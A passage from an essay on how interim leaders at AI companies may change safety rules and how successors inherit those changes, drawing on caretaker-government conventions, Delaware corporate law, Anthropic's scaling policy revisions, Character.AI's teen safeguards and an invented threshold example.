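Caretaker governments hold back partly because the body that supervises them is gone. During Australia's caretaker period, the government has no House of Representatives to answer to, and cabinet meets only by exception, according to PM&C's *Cabinet Handbook*. An interim chief executive still has a board, which can meet at short notice. Companies should therefore still keep interim leaders from making hard-to-reverse decisions alone, but the leader should normally refer them to the board, because waiting for a successor could take months. The comparison with governments is much closer when the board is in dispute, as OpenAI's was in November 2023. An interim leader then has nobody with settled authority to ask, and New Zealand's order of steps fits well.

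Democratic legitimacy is another difference between governments and companies. *Squaring a Circle*, a law article critical of how courts apply the Vacancies Act, discusses caretaker prime ministers alongside the need for senior officials to have such legitimacy. Lacking it gives a company's interim leader little reason for restraint, because the board appoints both interim and permanent leaders.

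Consultation is still useful, although a company has no opposition party. The successor is the obvious person to consult, once the board has chosen one. A new chief executive who starts in six weeks may have good reasons to want to hold back a release, and asking takes little time. But a successor still working out a notice period at a competitor shouldn't see confidential safety results, so the board may have to ask in general terms.

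New Zealand's rule that an outgoing government follows the incoming government's advice doesn't suit AI companies. A future chief executive has no authority at the company yet, and an interim leader who obeyed that person against their own judgement would resemble Alphonso's interim chief executive, who dismissed two founders only because the majority owner wanted it. If the interim leader and the future chief executive disagree, the board should hear both and decide.

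Time limits may work better in companies than in government. When an acting official's time runs out, the agency head takes over the duties reserved for the vacant post. If the vacant post is the agency head's, nobody can perform those duties. In a company, the board can take back decisions it delegated to the chief executive. Two details of the Act are worth copying. The time limit should run from the start of the vacancy, so that appointing a second interim leader doesn't restart it, and it should cover anyone who makes the post's decisions, whatever their title. The Act's 210-day limit is harder to copy, because interim chief executives often serve for longer.

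The rule that certain acts are automatically void should apply only in government. It is a penalty for defects in how someone came to hold an office, and boards normally appoint their interim leaders validly. Extending it to these leaders would leave customers unsure whether their contracts were valid and would stop boards from ratifying honest mistakes.

A rule that voids decisions by improperly appointed acting leaders could make emergencies more dangerous. If an acting head of safety orders a system shut down at night, the engineer shouldn't have to wonder whether a flaw in the appointment makes the order void. The shutdown should stand until someone with clear authority lifts it. Voiding a decision to release a model's weights openly also wouldn't undo the release.

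## Whether the changes bind the successor

A permanent leader who takes over from an interim one may find changed safety rules, new contracts and a recently released model. A decision binds the successor in law if undoing it requires someone else's consent or means breaking an enforceable promise. It binds in fact if nobody can undo it, whatever the law allows, as with published model weights. A reversible decision still binds the successor if they would lose so much money, time or trust by undoing it that keeping it looks better.

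A decision can constrain a successor in practice even when the law leaves them free to reverse it. If an interim head of safety drops a two-week test, the successor would face little legal obstacle to restoring it, but doing so may be expensive if customers have planned around the faster schedule.

### What one board can impose on the next

The closest Delaware ruling came out of a takeover fight. In August 1998 Mentor Graphics offered $12.125 a share for Quickturn, which made systems for checking chip designs, and set out to replace its directors. Quickturn had a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the directors cancel it. On 21 August the directors changed the plan so that, if shareholders elected a new majority, the new board couldn't cancel the pill for six months to help a buyer who had backed its election.

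The trial court found that the directors wanted to make any new board learn what the company was worth before selling it. An interim leader might defend a lock on a safety rule in much the same way, by saying it gives the successor time to understand the rule before dropping it. The court still rejected the directors' device as out of proportion to the threat.

Delaware's Supreme Court affirmed that judgment on a simpler ground. Justice Holland (1998) explained in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* that section 141(a) requires any limit on a board's authority to be in the certificate of incorporation, and Quickturn's certificate contained none. The device was invalid even though it restricted the new directors in only one respect. Holland stressed that negotiating a sale of the company is fundamentally important to shareholders. A court might consider a testing threshold less important,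 but a board that wants a safety rule to outlast its own tenure shouldn't rely on that.

The ruling protects new boards rather than new chief executives. A board can order an incoming chief executive not to change a safety rule for six months, because the chief executive works under its direction, but the board must remain free to change its mind. An interim chief executive has even less power to bind the directors.

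Quickturn's directors had also amended the bylaws to delay by at least 90 days any special meeting that shareholders requested. The trial court upheld that change, and Mentor didn't appeal. The comparison is loose, since the bylaw delayed a shareholders' meeting rather than a board decision. Still, the ruling suggests that a notice period is easier to defend than a ban, so a company might require two weeks' notice to all directors before a vote to loosen a safety rule.

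### Contracts that outlast a board

Ordinary contracts routinely limit later leaders. *Quickturn* doesn't void them, although Holland repeated an earlier warning that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it stops directors from carrying out their duties to the company and its shareholders.

Contracts with shareholders can go further and control the company's own decisions. Early in 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down many of the terms in a shareholder agreement at the investment bank Moelis. The legislature responded with section 122(18) of the General Corporation Law, in force since 1 August 2024. According to Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*, a company may now sign contracts that:

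- restrict or forbid specified actions by the company;
- require the consent of a named person or body before the company takes them;
- promise that the company, or particular people or bodies, will or won't take them.

According to its official summary, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) lets a company agree to limits on its actions in contracts with current or prospective shareholders, and those limits need not appear in its certificate of incorporation. A parent company that owns shares could therefore obtain a right to refuse any open-weight release, and a new board would inherit that restriction. A safety charity that owns no shares and doesn't plan to buy any couldn't rely on this provision.

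Saul Ewing's *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law and Alternative Entity Statutes* describes the power as the board's, so an interim chief executive should never sign such an agreement alone. The company must also receive at least a minimum benefit in return. Zeberkiewicz (2024) notes in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* that the section also covers older agreements, except in lawsuits that were pending or finished before August 2024. A successor therefore can't dismiss a shareholder's veto merely because the company granted it before the law changed.

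The Moelis court pointed to other routes, according to Mondaq's *Moelis and Its Aftermath*. A company can amend its certificate or issue a "golden share", which carries specific governance rights but no economic ones. An AI company could give an independent trust a golden share that lets it veto the loosening of certain safety rules. That would bind successors much more firmly than a policy, and an interim leader couldn't arrange it alone.

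An ordinary change to a safety policy has none of this protection, so the successor can reverse it through the company's usual amendment procedure.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A published promise can look more binding than it is. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which implied it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It removed that language in February 2026. Permanent leaders made the change, and Dario Amodei was chief executive when the company made the pledge and when it withdrew it.

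Williams and Freund point out that the pledge had always contained an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This second exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the commitment was firmer than it was.

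Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for a single company. The new policy includes safety goals that the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The old pledge was weak in any case, because the people it bound could undo it.

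The pledge did put some pressure on Anthropic to keep it, since withdrawing it led some people to trust the company's other commitments less. Anthropic withdrew it anyway. The prospect of losing trust would probably restrain an interim leader even less, because the successor would have to deal with most of the loss. The blogger thezvi argues that openly withdrawing a commitment is more honest than silently breaking it later, and much better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. A successor who wants to drop an interim leader's promise should also do so openly.

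Nine months after removing the pledge, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The people in charge mattered more than the written pledge, both when Anthropic removed it and when it paused releases, and a successor could decide differently.

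Judgements about thresholds are even easier to reverse than written policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true. But a new leader who expected slower progress could reach the opposite conclusion without changing the policy.

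### What Character.AI's successor kept

At Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, a successor went further than the interim leader. The founders left for Google in August 2024, and the general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. By December, families had sued the company over harm to teenagers. Under Perella, the company announced a separate, more restrictive model for users under 18, and plans for parental controls and a reminder after an hour of use.

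Karandeep Anand became the permanent chief executive in June 2025. That October the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Perella's measures did not oblige Anand to do this, though they may have made it easier, because the company already ran a separate service for teenagers.

The case shows that a successor's review shouldn't be limited to keeping or cancelling the interim leader's change, since the right answer may be a stricter rule. It doesn't show that Anand could have loosened the rules as freely as he tightened them, because removing the teenagers' safeguards while lawsuits were under way would have been legally risky and looked terrible.

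### Controlling how long a change lasts

A company can settle in advance how long an interim leader's changes will last. The main ways to do this differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Board ratification | The directors | The change stays, unless the mandate makes it depend on ratification |
| Expiry clause | Whoever wants to keep the change | The old rule returns |
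| Mandatory review by the successor | The successor | The change stays, unless missing the deadline has a consequence |
| Higher bar for reversal | Whoever wants to undo the change | The change stays |

Ratification, in which the directors approve a change afterwards, makes clear who answers for it. It can also bind the successor more tightly, because a new chief executive may be able to reverse an interim leader's decision alone but will usually need the board's agreement to reverse one it has ratified. The directors can avoid this by stating in their resolution that the successor may restore the old rule without another vote. Ratification fails if the directors approve ten changes as one agenda item without examining each one, or vote after the company has published a model under the new rule.

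An expiry clause takes effect without a meeting, but it fails if the interim leader can renew the change. A 60-day change with three renewals lasts 240 days, which is most of a typical interim term, so only the board or the successor should be able to extend it. If the old rule returns overnight, a hosted model that met only the looser rule is in breach, so the clause should say how long staff have to add safeguards or withdraw the model. It should also forbid publishing any weights under the looser rule before ratification.

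Anthropic already requires something like a successor's review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report to look back at certain models that the company put to internal use between reports, and to explain how it made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable given what it has learned since. However, the officers who approve the report may have made the decisions themselves, whereas a new leader has less to defend. If the interim leader gets the permanent job, a director should do the review instead.

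A successor's review can also come too early. A new leader who must confirm a list of changes in the first week will rely on the staff who proposed them. A deadline about two months after the successor arrives leaves time to question other people and repeat a test.

A stricter requirement for reversing a rule, such as a unanimous board vote, protects bad rules as well as good ones from a successor. After *Quickturn*, a board can't rely on such a requirement in an ordinary policy to restrain a later board. Even if the requirement is in the certificate, leaders can keep the rule's wording and interpret it more loosely. The requirement suits a few rules that permanent leaders have tested for years, but is a poor choice for a rule an interim leader adopted last month.

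### Should loosening lapse and tightening stay?

Under one proposal that combines these devices, a looser rule would lapse unless the board ratified it, while a stricter rule would stay in force until the successor reviewed it. This fits the conditional view of what interim leaders may decide alone.

Keeping interim leaders' stricter rules by default needs a different justification from cancelling their looser ones by default. Suppose interim leaders are right four times out of five, whether they tighten or loosen a rule, and nobody reviews the change. Keeping a stricter rule is then sensible unless a mistaken one does more than four times as much harm as a sound one does good. Cancelling a looser rule is harder to defend, because the cancellation will be a mistake four times out of five. It is worthwhile only if a bad loosening does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good.

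Rules against catastrophic misuse easily meet that condition. A rule on how often testers repeat a routine check may not, and making it lapse would only create paperwork. The proposal therefore makes sense for the safety framework but not for every working procedure in the safety department.

Critics could fairly object that the proposal favours caution by default, so a company would become more restrictive with each vacancy without anyone deciding that it should. If each interim leader adds four stricter rules and each successor has time to review only three, five vacancies leave five rules that nobody has examined. Some of those rules will do harm, for example by blocking a nurse's questions about an overdose.

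The default could also discourage useful caution. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Staff who expect every temporary restriction to become permanent have a similar reason to oppose the next one.

The objection justifies changing the proposal, but not rejecting it. Stricter rules should have a review date too. If the successor misses that date, the rule stays in force for the moment and a director puts it on the agenda of the next board meeting. If six more months pass without a decision, the rule lapses unless it guards against severe or irreversible harm.

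The successor also needs an easy way to remove an interim leader's restrictions. If that took a full board vote, the interim leader could bind the successor by tightening a rule without anyone's approval. Unless the company's framework requires more, the successor should need only one other person's agreement to restore the last rule that the board or a permanent leader approved. If evidence of real danger has emerged in the meantime, the directors should decide whether to restore it.

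A single revision can loosen some commitments and tighten others. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the pledge to pause and turned its most demanding future security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also introduced Risk Reports and left existing safeguards in place. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and became more positive after studying it, so even specialists can struggle to judge whether such a revision makes a policy looser or stricter overall.

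The simplest approach is to split the package wherever its parts make sense separately. If an interim leader drops one test and independently improves another, the first change can lapse while the second stays. But if the leader dropped one test on condition that the other was improved, both changes should lapse together, or the company will end up with a combination that nobody proposed. A package that people can't classify should count as loosening and go to the board.

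### A threshold change from April to October 2027

An invented example shows how the devices work together. A company tests each new model on 50 simulated cyberattack tasks and requires extra safeguards if the model completes at least ten (20%). The acting head of safety discovers that five tasks are faulty because the model can read the answer in a file. She wants to raise the threshold to 15 tasks (30%) to allow for these. She also wants outside experts to attack every new model before release, which she thinks is worthwhile whatever the threshold.

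| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 April | The acting head adopts both changes with the interim chief executive's agreement. The higher threshold covers hosted models only, permits no release before the board votes, and lapses on 4 June. The outside test has no end date but needs a review. |
| 6 April | The directors receive the new text, the reasons for it and a tester's written objection. |
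| 5 May | The company must by now have published the change and a justification in California, if the threshold is part of its framework there. |
| 20 May | The board ratifies the higher threshold until 1 October, tells staff to repair the five tasks, and lets the successor restore the old figure without another vote. |
| 14 June | The company releases a hosted model that completed 14 tasks, or 28%. |
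| 2 August | The permanent head of safety starts work and receives the handover record. |
| 20 September | Staff run the repaired test. The same model completes 11 tasks, or 22%. |
| 1 October | The successor restores the 20% threshold, adds the extra safeguards to the model and keeps the outside test. |

The tester had objected that raising the threshold by five tasks was fair only if a model would fail all five faulty tasks once staff had repaired them. The model completed two of those five honestly, as well as nine of the others. The higher threshold therefore let through a model that a working test would have caught.

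The acting head's reasoning was plausible and the board agreed with it, but the end date limited the damage. Without one, the 30% threshold could easily have outlasted the faulty tasks, and a later model could have completed 14 genuine attacks without triggering extra safeguards.

If the directors hadn't voted by 4 June, the old threshold would have returned and the June model would have needed the safeguards from the start. If the successor had confirmed the change on her first day, she would have done so before the new results existed, but the board's deadline would still have ended the change in October. The remaining harm is whatever people did with the model during the 15 weeks before the safeguards arrived.

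### What the handover record should contain

The successor in the example could correct the mistake partly because the tester's objection was still on file. For each change to a safety rule and each hard-to-reverse decision, the handover record should contain:

- the old and new wording, the dates, and the names of the people who proposed and approved the change;
- the evidence, including results that pointed the other way and any forecast behind the decision;
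- the dissent, in the dissenters' own words;
- the alternatives and why the interim leader rejected them (in the example, suspending the five faulty tasks until staff had repaired them);
- how to reverse the decision, including whose approval that takes, which models and contracts depend on it, and when reversal will become harder.

Parts of Anthropic's public record are good models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text of former safety goals. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It declared the goal complete in October. The page still shows the original target date, the company's initial confidence, and how it planned to measure success, so a newcomer can compare the claim of completion with the original goal.

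Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the policy changes since the previous report, including two revised thresholds, in one section. An incoming leader could read that section in a few minutes instead of comparing several versions of the policy. The policy requires internal feedback on a Risk Report to go to the board and the Trust along with the report. A handover record should likewise include criticism in its original wording, because a departing leader who summarises a colleague's objection may unintentionally weaken it.

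An interim leader who writes the record of decisions in the last week already knows how some decisions turned out, and will tend to remember better reasons for them than the real ones. Staff should instead write each entry on the day of the decision and add later results separately. Someone other than the interim leader should keep the file, so that it survives a sudden or angry departure.

Lawyers may object to recording dissent because people who sue the company could obtain the record. That risk is real, and a company may reasonably have its lawyers review the entry. But they shouldn't remove the dissent, because the successor would then have to rediscover the problem, possibly after another release.

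The record also needs to be short enough that the successor will read it. A successor who receives 300 pages on the first morning will probably ask a colleague for a summary, and that colleague may be the person who proposed the changes. One page for each decision is usually enough, with the next expiry date at the top and the test results attached.
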